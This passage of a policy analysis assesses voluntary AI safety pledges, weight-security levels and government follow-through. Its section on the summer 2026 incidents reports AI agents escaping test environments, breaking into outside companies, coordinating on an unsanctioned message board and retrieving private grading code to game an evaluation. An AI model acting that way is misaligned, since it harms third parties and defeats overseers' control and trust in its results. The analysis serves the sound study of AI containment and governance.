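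Outside pressure probably did more than either the 2 percent target or the tables. Russia had seized Crimea before the 2014 pledge, and many European governments would have rearmed after 2022 without the target. Donald Trump repeatedly threatened to withhold protection from allies that spent too little. The pledge made this pressure more specific, because an American president could demand that Germany reach a figure it had already accepted, and German ministers could cite the same figure in budget negotiations at home. Climate finance donors faced no equivalent pressure, since the recipient countries had little to threaten them with.

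On this evidence, a softly worded spending pledge can still work if each signatory has its own target, all use the same definition, and someone with influence cares about the result. OpenAI had its own target of 20 percent and later came under considerable pressure over it, but published no regular figures. The UK institute has a yearly budget that Parliament can follow, but Britain has made no commitment to other countries to provide it. An AI pledge modelled on NATO's would commit each government and company to a share of its own AI spending, as the scientists in Science proposed, and have one body publish the results every year. Signatories would still have to agree on which spending counts as safety, and the attack on Hugging Face may have made governments more willing to press them for an answer.

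## Security promises and the record since

Security is harder to trace than money because a company that describes its defenses in detail helps attackers. Outsiders therefore learn about security mostly from what companies choose to publish and from security failures.

The declarations contain four kinds of security measure: protecting model weights from theft, guarding against insiders, containing models during testing and internal use, and reporting incidents. Companies first promised to guard against theft and insiders in the White House commitments of July 2023 and repeated the promise in Seoul in 2024. The clearest wording on containment dates from autumn 2026, after models had broken into other organisations' systems.

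### RAND's five security levels

A promise to protect something is vague unless it specifies the kind of attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defines a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
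| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
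| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Some use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. An attacker needs only one method that works, so excellent software security doesn't make up for an employee who takes bribes.

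The speed limit at SL4 relies on the files being large. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte per second leave the building, a thief needs 23 days to copy them, and monitors have that long to notice. The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and badly hinder legitimate use.

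They disagreed even more about the highest levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has set out a first version of a detailed standard, and Nevo, who led the RAND study, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo expects AI models themselves to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous.

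The levels describe what a defense can stop. They don't specify which level a given model needs, and neither do any of the AI declarations.

### What each promise would take

| Measure | Firmest wording | What keeping it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights from theft | Seoul, 2024: companies "invest in cybersecurity" | SL3 against organised criminals, SL4 or SL5 against states |
| Guarding against insiders | Seoul, 2024: companies invest in "insider threat safeguards" | SL3 |
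| Containing models in tests and internal use | White House pledge, September 2026: staff with authority to keep models from hacking; Paris Call, November 2026: shutdown mechanisms | Only partly covered by RAND's levels |
| Reporting incidents | Paris Call, November 2026: reporting and early warning systems | SL2 includes incident reporting, but a useful promise also needs a recipient and a deadline |

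The first two promises share a clause in the AGORA copy of the Seoul text, where companies affirm that they will invest in both kinds of safeguard "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Even a company at SL1 could claim to have done that. The reference to insiders is more demanding if taken seriously. RAND left insiders out of SL2, while warning that they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that wants to stop its employees from stealing a model therefore needs SL3.

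Publicly known leaks suggest that insiders and partners deserve this attention. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model. In both cases, someone with legitimate access passed the model on, so nobody had to hack the developer.

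SL3 is burdensome mainly because it gets in the way of work. Some of RAND's experts said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impossible. But researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, an undated talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI. A laboratory that allows this does not meet SL2, though the speaker expected the practice to become rarer.

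The Seoul promise also does not cover the methods a company uses to build its models. Someone can pass on a training technique in a short conversation or learn it by glancing at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) found 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposed a separate set of five levels for protecting it. A company could keep its weights secure and still have the knowledge a competitor needs to train a similar model stolen.

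Containment needs different measures, because RAND designed its levels to stop people from stealing weights. A company could reach SL3, protect its weights from theft, and still run a test in which its agents can reach the internet and attack someone else. To contain a model during a test, a company has to cut the test machines off from outside networks, check before each run that the separation works, watch what the model does, and have someone on duty with the authority to stop it. The isolation required at SL4 and SL5 would help with the first step.

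Countries had already recognised in Seoul, according to the UK government, that severe risks could come from a model's ability "to evade human oversight". They committed to working with companies on appropriate safeguards but did not specify any. The companies' text from that week has no clause on isolating a model during a test. The shutdown clause in the Paris Call, two and a half years later, covers training and internal use, but a company can comply by having a way to stop a model that has already escaped.

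Signatories were vaguest about reporting. In Seoul the companies agreed to "work toward information sharing", which doesn't commit them to share anything in particular. European and Californian rules set deadlines. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice undertake to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. But the Californian definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it may not cover a model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

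### The levels that companies claim

Companies say little about which level they have reached. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said the information is "not publicly stated anywhere" before offering a personal estimate. Wang and colleagues' audit of the White House commitments found that at least ten of 16 companies published no evidence that they protected their weights.

Some developers publish security targets, and Google DeepMind's safety framework comes closest to using RAND's scale directly. Its 2025 versions recommend security in line with SL2 for models that could give substantial help with serious cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These are recommendations for models with certain abilities, so they do not show what protection a particular Gemini model has today.

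Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had applied its third security standard, ASL-3, to a new model. It said the standard should stop most attackers, including criminal groups. It excluded from this claim states that specifically target Anthropic and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can obtain lasting access to the systems that process the weights. RAND includes insiders at SL3, so Anthropic was claiming something close to SL3 without one of its hardest parts. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its Grok models, a goal also close to SL3. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists types of security control without placing them on RAND's scale.

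These statements are more informative than the Seoul clause because all of them except OpenAI's identify an attacker. But the companies are still assessing themselves. RAND described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it does not certify anyone. Until a skilled outsider tests its security, a company can honestly but mistakenly believe that it has reached SL3.

### The incidents of summer 2026

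In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation of its agents in an environment it believed was isolated. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Those 700 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

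According to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on 19 July five agents used the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. A human employee who did this would count as an insider threat, but programmes against such threats usually consist of vetting, training and monitoring people.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were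 real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). In September, the Indian Express reported that Google's model had entered the systems of three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

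#### Whether a promise covered them

All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to test their models against severe threats. Cybersecurity evaluations are part of that testing, so the companies were doing what they had promised when their models got out. No clause required them to run the tests in a sealed environment.

The best argument that OpenAI broke its word rests on the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose severe risks a company cannot keep below its own thresholds. The wording of that promise makes a breach arguable but not clear. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, so it will struggle to show that it can manage the risks. But its April 2025 framework reserved the word "severe" for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage,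 and the attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that. OpenAI could also reply that the threshold concerns what a model could do after release, with safeguards in place, and that it runs such tests to find out.

The case against Anthropic is weaker, because its four incidents began with a configuration error and the Seoul text does not cover carelessness in testing. But Anthropic had also promised in February to produce regular risk reports, and an honest report would probably have had to mention the break-ins. Under the Seoul text, the conclusion for Meta and Google is the same as for Anthropic. Neither of those two companies had promised to contain a model during a test.

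The governments' promise in Seoul to work with companies on safeguards against models that evade oversight also applied to these escapes, but it is too vague for anyone to say whether the governments broke it. Any safeguards for test environments that they worked on over the next two years did not prevent the escapes.

After the incidents, all four companies signed the White House pledge of 29 September, which included the previously missing promise to keep models from hacking into systems (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). In November, OpenAI, which developed the attacker, and Hugging Face, its victim, both signed the Paris Call. The incidents seem to have shaped these commitments more than earlier commitments had shaped the companies' conduct.

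#### Why the companies disclosed them

Companies had disclosed smaller escapes of this kind before. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model had exploited a misconfigured test machine to get the answer to a security exercise, without leaving the company's own infrastructure. The incident had no victim and OpenAI was under no obvious pressure to report it, so the habit of publishing test results leads to some disclosure on its own.

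Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 attack, had its own records of it and could have published them, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Anthropic made its first disclosure before the end of July, and Meta's and Google's cases became public in the weeks after that. The Seoul promise to "work toward information sharing" was by then more than two years old. The timing suggests that the attack prompted the other companies to search their records, or made it riskier for them to keep quiet about what they already knew. A sense of duty under the Seoul text may have played some part, but it cannot explain why three companies came forward within about six weeks of one another.

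The more complete information came from people with the power to request it. METR could describe the message board because OpenAI let it investigate. The attorney general's inquiry produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control. UK government testers reported a Claude incident that was not among Anthropic's four.

#### What a count of incidents leaves out

The number of known incidents depends on how closely developers monitor their tests and whether they disclose what they find. Suppose two developers each have ten escapes in a year. One monitors every test, finds all ten and publishes them. The other monitors a tenth of its tests, finds one and reports it as an isolated case. The careful developer looks ten times worse. For the same reason, the known incidents don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic contain their models less well than a developer that has reported nothing.

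Theft of weights is harder still to count, because a successful thief leaves the original in place. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. Such intruders usually stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Incidents can show that a defense failed, as they did in July, but a year without a reported theft is poor evidence of good security because a theft may have gone unnoticed.

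### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, six days after the Paris Call, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which has a different idea of security. The declaration came out of Pax Silica, a group that Washington founded in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. The other signatories are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Only Japan and the United Kingdom had also signed the Paris Call.

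The State Department's text, as quoted and summarised in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), calls for protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capacity whose theft could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications. The signatories call safeguarding both "a shared endeavour" and say each participant's security is "strengthened by the vigilance of all".

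They proposed five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of "super intelligence", the State Department's term for advanced AI, in important economic sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security
- security and resilience of super intelligence

The declaration sets out a common framework for identifying sensitive assets, and its signatories want stronger enforcement of their national rules against undue access to those assets. The wording has become somewhat firmer within a year. In the earlier Pax Silica Declaration, in a copy on the Lithuanian government's site, participants "understand the importance" of cooperating on such enforcement. As Bureaucracy Times noted, the new text still leaves open how governments will carry out these commitments and how anyone will measure the results.

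In this declaration, security means keeping AI and its inputs safe from hostile states, thieves and disruption. Safety from the model itself is a different problem, since an agent can leave its test environment without anyone stealing a chip or blocking a port. More careful testing of OpenAI's agents would have made the assets on the State Department's list safer only as possible targets of those agents. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who convened the signing, had described danger in June in terms of threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity.

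Whoever steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so protecting them against theft also serves safety. The definition of sensitive technology is broad enough to cover model weights and the training methods that RAND wants companies to protect. RAND judged that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, and the San Francisco signatories are governments that could provide it. The fifth working group would be the natural place to start. But the reported text doesn't commit the signatories to any security level or require anything of the companies that hold the weights.

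#### The $250 million fund

Press accounts connect the declaration with money announced eight months before it. In March 2026 the State Department said that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate $250 million" in foreign assistance for a Pax Silica Fund, as quoted in Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. The fund, which is unrelated to Nvidia's pledge of the same size, is for mining and processing critical minerals and for infrastructure and manufacturing. None of its announced purposes involves research on making models safe.

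Helberg also described a consortium of investors, including SoftBank and the state funds Temasek and Mubadala, with up to $1 trillion in assets under management, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). That figure covers all the assets these investors manage, and they have not promised to spend them on supply chains. The American contribution of $250 million would equal 0.025 percent of $1 trillion.

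Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The first project to draw on the fund is the "Silicon Highway", a system that would use cryptography to confirm where cargo comes from. The State Department's Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs invited bids to build it in *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026). The system would begin in Panama and cost up to $50 million, but the public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed a recipient by 17 November.

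Reactions to Pax Silica have focused on who belongs to it. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, defended the initiative but reported complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. According to Bean, the wider group has 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, so fewer than half of its members signed in San Francisco.

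### The Nuclear Security Summits

Governments have made more specific non-binding security promises before. President Obama convened the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010, with 47 countries, to keep terrorists from obtaining the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. Further summits followed in Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington (2016). Each summit produced a cautiously worded joint communiqué, much like Bletchley's. But countries also brought their own pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts", and reported at the next summit on what they had done.

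Ukraine pledged in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium before the next summit, with American help. The last shipment left in March 2012, days before that summit opened in Seoul. Two years later Russia seized Crimea, where Ukraine had kept some of the uranium.

The Arms Control Association, a US research group, counted 67 national pledges from 2010 and found that countries had completed about 80 percent of them by 2012. In 2016 the White House counted more than 260 pledges from the first three summits and reported that countries had completed nearly three quarters of them, or roughly 190.

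These rates have the same weakness as compliance rates for AI companies. Countries chose their own pledges, and some chose things they had already done. The White House's list for 2010 includes Chile's removal of its highly enriched uranium, which had left the country a month before the summit. Counting pledges also gives hosting a workshop the same weight as emptying a reactor of bomb material. The United States was already paying to remove such material before the summits, so some of it would have moved anyway.

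The physical results are more convincing. Obama said in 2016 that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tonnes of uranium and plutonium from over 50 facilities in 30 countries. Ukraine's schedule suggests that a summit date can at least speed up a slow project, as the Seoul deadline later did for AI safety frameworks. The main gap was that the summits dealt mostly with civilian material, while armed forces hold more than four fifths of the world's weapons-usable stocks.

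AI developers could use the same method without a treaty. At one summit, a company might pledge that by the next no single employee will be able to copy its model weights, and name an outside assessor to check. This would make the Seoul text's promise to "invest" more concrete by committing the company to one measurable part of SL3. Compliance would be harder to verify than a uranium shipment, because inspectors can weigh uranium on arrival, while a company could make a second copy of its weights the day after the assessor leaves.

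The nuclear arrangement depended on leaders continuing to meet. Russia stayed away from the 2016 summit, which was the last. About 40 governments kept a contact group, and ministers still meet at International Atomic Energy Agency conferences, but the cycle of new pledges and progress reports to heads of government ended. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit that scores countries' nuclear security, found in 2020 that progress had slowed significantly, and in 2023 that security was getting worse in some areas. Leaders had also pressed countries to ratify a 2005 amendment that strengthened the treaty on protecting nuclear material. The amendment became binding in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit, and did not need further summits to stay in force.

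## What states did after signing

Governments that signed the AI declarations founded institutes to test models, linked the institutes in a network, commissioned a scientific report and asked the OECD to collect disclosures from companies. These steps are public, but some would have happened without any declaration. Readers can better judge how many by checking whether a government had planned a step before it signed, whether non-signatories did the same, and whether officials cite the declaration as a reason.

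### National institutes

Britain planned its institute before the Bletchley declaration. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened, and it grew out of a taskforce announced that spring. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November, the day governments published the declaration. Designing an agency takes longer than a day, so the declaration can't have caused this one either. Both governments may have moved faster because they wanted something to announce around the summit. The EU's AI Office came out of the negotiations over the AI Act.

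The later institutes are more likely to have resulted from the commitments. Japan opened one in February 2024, and Singapore designated an existing research centre as its institute that May. Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November 2024, the month in which the institutes first met as a network. India and France announced theirs in late January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. As with the companies' safety frameworks, the dates cluster around the meetings.

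Few non-signatories are available for comparison because nearly every country with a large AI industry signed the declaration at Bletchley. Taiwan was not invited, but its digital ministry opened a centre for evaluating AI systems in December 2023, about five weeks after the summit. Only about ten of the 28 countries at Bletchley have founded an AI safety institute or something close to one. Technical capacity and the British and American examples probably influenced which governments did so more than the declaration did.

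### Tracing the origins of the network

A summit could plausibly make more difference to the founding of a network than of an institute, because only a network needs several governments to agree. Researchers often use process tracing to explain a single event when they have no comparison group. They set out the steps that would connect the supposed cause to the outcome, work out what evidence each step should have left, and look for it. They do the same for rival explanations.

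In the Seoul Statement of Intent of 21 May 2024, leaders declared their ambition to develop a network, and the institutes launched one in San Francisco that November. The statement may have led to the launch, but the governments might have created the network without it.

On 1 April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum on testing models together and said they would seek similar partnerships with other countries. The idea of wider cooperation was therefore at least seven weeks older than the Seoul statement, which favours the rival explanation. However, the two governments presented the memorandum as following through on commitments made at Bletchley, so that earlier summit may have had some influence.

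Nine of the network's ten founding members had signed in Seoul. Kenya joined without having signed, while Germany and Italy signed but did not join separately from the EU. This close overlap does not show that signing led governments to join, because a government that already wanted a network would have done both.

The network launched six months to the day after the statement and two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. American officials had announced the launch meeting in September, so the election result did not prompt it.

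The last step is to check the reasons participants gave. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as "affirming and building on" the Seoul statement. If the founders had not mentioned Seoul, it would be hard to argue that Seoul led them to create the network, but the mention proves little because diplomats routinely cite earlier texts. A memo in which a reluctant finance ministry agreed to pay because its leader had signed in Seoul would be much stronger evidence, since the rival explanation couldn't account for it, but no such memo is public.

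Britain and the United States would probably have made a series of bilateral agreements even without the Seoul statement. The statement probably helped combine these into one group sooner.

### The network's new name and its joint tests

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. At the launch a year earlier, the institutes had said they "aim to advance AI safety", whereas the British announcement stressed that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it. The two leading members had already changed their own names, Britain's to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and the American one's to the Center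 for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

The practical work changed less than the names. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered cybersecurity and AI agents. Britain and the United States also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. The April 2024 memorandum had already provided for a joint test, so this work too began before Seoul. No group of governments outside the network seems to have run comparable tests, but few governments outside it have the staff or access to models to do so.

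The members completed their first guide to good practice in 2026. According to the British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to define what a test is for, keep results comparable, get a model to perform at its best, and record what happened. The guide advises independent evaluators but doesn't oblige developers to give them access or act on what they find.

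Earlier that year the members had agreed that evaluators should publish their methods so that others can repeat a test. They had not settled what to withhold about dangerous capabilities or how flexible a reporting template should be, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. These questions became more pressing in November 2026, when the Paris Call's signatories promised to publish their findings in a standard format.

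The United States did not sign the Paris Call, but AISI still listed the country as a member of the network in 2026. Technical cooperation has therefore outlasted the US administration that helped start it, which is some evidence that the network has a lasting effect. Cooperation may have been easier to sustain because the members focused on how to measure a model's abilities and left aside how much risk is acceptable.

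### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has the clearest connection to the Bletchley summit of anything that followed it. Sunak had proposed the report a week before the summit, on the model of the UN's climate panel, but Britain could not produce it alone because other governments had to nominate experts.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace the mandate for the second edition to the leaders at Bletchley, as does India's IT minister in a foreword. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The British institute supplies part of the secretariat. The list of nominating countries includes China and India but not the United States.

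Governments kept this promise, though it required little of them. The report makes no policy recommendations and states that its findings don't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported the work, so a minister can welcome it and then ignore it. It may still influence policy indirectly, by making it harder for an official to claim that nobody had warned of a risk.

The UN General Assembly set up a similar scientific panel on AI in 2025, and the United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. Without Bletchley, governments would probably still have an international assessment by now, but it would have come about two years later and might have paid less attention to the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition to risks at the frontier partly to complement the UN panel's work.

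### Company reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7 governments kept their promise to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations voluntarily apply the Hiroshima code of conduct. Their ministers made the promise in Trento in March 2024 and then, according to the UK government, asked the OECD to design a system. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries and launched it in February 2025.

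Participating organisations answer 39 questions, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counted 24 reports by late November 2025. Japanese organisations, from the country where the process began, filed nine of them and American ones filed seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two apiece, while South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark had a single report each. No organisation from Britain, France or Italy filed a report, although their governments helped to create the code.

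Five of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments filed reports: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Chinese developers were not eligible, because the system is open only to organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or a partner body, or that adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation. The annex by Bogen and colleagues also lists a South Korean preparatory school, which filed 14 pages. Anthropic filed 10 pages and Microsoft filed 60.

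Most answers were general and hard to verify. For example, organisations described attacking their own models to find weaknesses but rarely gave error rates or other results. Most organisations also did not separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something without asking how. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, which the organisation can later change. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the system filed a report.

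According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participating organisations said the exercise had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. These are volunteers' accounts of their own improvement, so they deserve some caution. Participants also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. But without comparisons, customers and journalists can hardly reward the better companies, and companies put less of their reputation at risk.

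Even when conduct matches the G7 code, the code may not be the cause. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies cited EU legislation as an influence on their approach. A company that tests for a risk because EU law requires it can report the same test as evidence that it follows the G7 code.

The OECD launched a second version of its reporting framework in Paris in May 2026, with different questions for companies that build models and companies that use them. More than 50 organisations, including Cohere and Mistral, pledged to file reports, according to the OECD (2026). Many of them are French, just as many of the first reports were Japanese, so host governments seem good at recruiting their own companies. The next review will cover reports submitted by 1 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

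### The G7 compliance scores

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, grades G7 governments on how well they keep their summit promises. Each year its volunteers choose some of these promises and check what each government did over the following year. The governments score well on promises about AI and digital subjects.

| Summit | Promise | Average score | Members with only partial compliance |
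|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Increase trust in the digital ecosystem and counter authoritarian approaches | 94% | Italy |
| 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% | France |
| 2025 | Sustain investment in helping smaller businesses adopt AI | 88% | Japan, United States |
| 2025 | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% | Japan, United Kingdom |

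A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the promise. To get a percentage, the group adds one to the average and divides by two. On help for smaller businesses in 2025, six of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU) received +1 and two received 0, for an average of 0.75, which converts to 87.5 percent. This conversion makes weak results look better than they are. If all eight members had only begun the work, the score would still be 50 percent.

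The bar for full marks is also low. For the 2024 promise, *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required four "strong actions", which could include putting AI into school curricula or funding research on how AI will change work. A large government is likely to do four such things in a year anyway. *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) cited the Online News Act as part of the evidence for Canada's full marks on digital trust, though the act's main purpose is to make online platforms pay news publishers.

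The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020), which sets the scoring rules, is inconsistent about whether the promise must have caused the action. In one passage, a government that fulfils a promise by chance has not complied, while in another, an action counts even if the government was not consciously acting on the summit promise. The manual also gives a member −1 if the volunteers find no evidence either way, so a government that acts quietly can score as badly as one that does nothing.

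The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the summit's 148 commitments, none of them about the safety of frontier models. The summit had produced little on that subject to assess. *G7 France* (Scott) counted a record 70 commitments on AI and other digital technology in 2025, about two thirds of them on AI, but *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) observed that the leaders had mostly left out the governance of the most advanced systems. The high compliance scores therefore show that G7 governments promote the use of AI, which they had economic reasons to do even without a summit.

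### The United States and Britain after Seoul

Governments' choices about what to sign are also evidence, and the three countries with the most influence on the series made different choices.

| Text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | No | Yes |
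| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, by 22 September 2026 | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, by 10 November 2026 | No | Yes | No |

In Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States did not sign the summit's statement. A year later, the United States endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit, where Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the country would "totally reject global governance of AI".

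The two American positions in New Delhi are compatible, since the declaration speaks of voluntary and non-binding frameworks. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by summit participants from the US think tank Brookings, suggests that Washington may be open to cooperation of that kind. The summit may also have moved towards the American position. Bletchley had been a closed meeting about risks, whereas New Delhi drew 300,000 people and was, according to Brookings, "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The main subjects were how to spread AI and who would benefit, and the American delegation promoted exports of American chips and models there.

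Host governments played a large part in this shift. Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states have the final say over the agenda of such meetings, even when companies and campaigners take part. The Bletchley text did not oblige later hosts to keep safety as the subject. Governments kept their promise to go on meeting, but by 2026 the meetings were mostly about other topics. Safety became a central topic again only that autumn, outside the summit series and after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems.

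Whether a state signed can be a poor guide to what it does. Britain refused to sign in Paris but kept its institute, helped run the International AI Safety Report and took over as coordinator of the network. Many governments that did sign have no one testing frontier models.

### China's participation and its domestic rules

China signed at Bletchley, in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi. It is listed among the countries that nominated experts for the 2026 safety report, but it doesn't belong to the network of institutes. It has also promoted its own alternatives. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before Bletchley, and in July 2025 China proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation.

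China had binding rules on AI before the first summit, held at Bletchley in November 2023. Its regulations on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those on synthetic media in January 2023 and those on generative AI in August 2023. A national standards committee published a framework for managing AI risks in September 2024 and revised it a year later. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. Chinese officials usually present such measures as domestic policy or as part of China's own initiative, and the later measures continue the programme that was under way before the summit.

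The best candidate for an effect of the summits is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing universities and laboratories that Chinese institutions launched around the Paris summit in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. China would have had little need for a counterpart if other countries had no institutes, so the British and American institutes probably had some influence on how China presents its safety work abroad. There is little sign that they changed what Chinese developers must do.

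### Two readings of the shared texts

Supporters of soft law can point out that the United States and China, which agree on little about technology, have both put their names to two AI texts. A treaty would almost certainly have excluded one of them. The Bletchley text warned of catastrophic harm and led to a scientific report whose panel included a Chinese nominee. Officials who meet every year also know whom to call in an emergency, which could be valuable even if nobody can measure the benefit beforehand.

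Sceptics answer that both countries signed because the texts made no demands on them. In autumn 2026, neither country had signed the more demanding Paris Call a day after its publication, which supports this view.

Neither reading explains every case. The United States refused the 2025 Paris statement even though it was also mild, so undemanding wording isn't enough to keep a government that dislikes the politics of a text. The United States and China both accepted strong language about danger at Bletchley, so the subject of catastrophic risk did not by itself drive either of them away. The obstacle seems to be specific duties. For example, a promise to notify each other when a model escapes from a test would burden each government but might still serve both. If the two countries signed such a promise and one of them then notified the other of an escape, the supporters would have much better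 evidence than they have now.

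## How binding treaties perform by comparison

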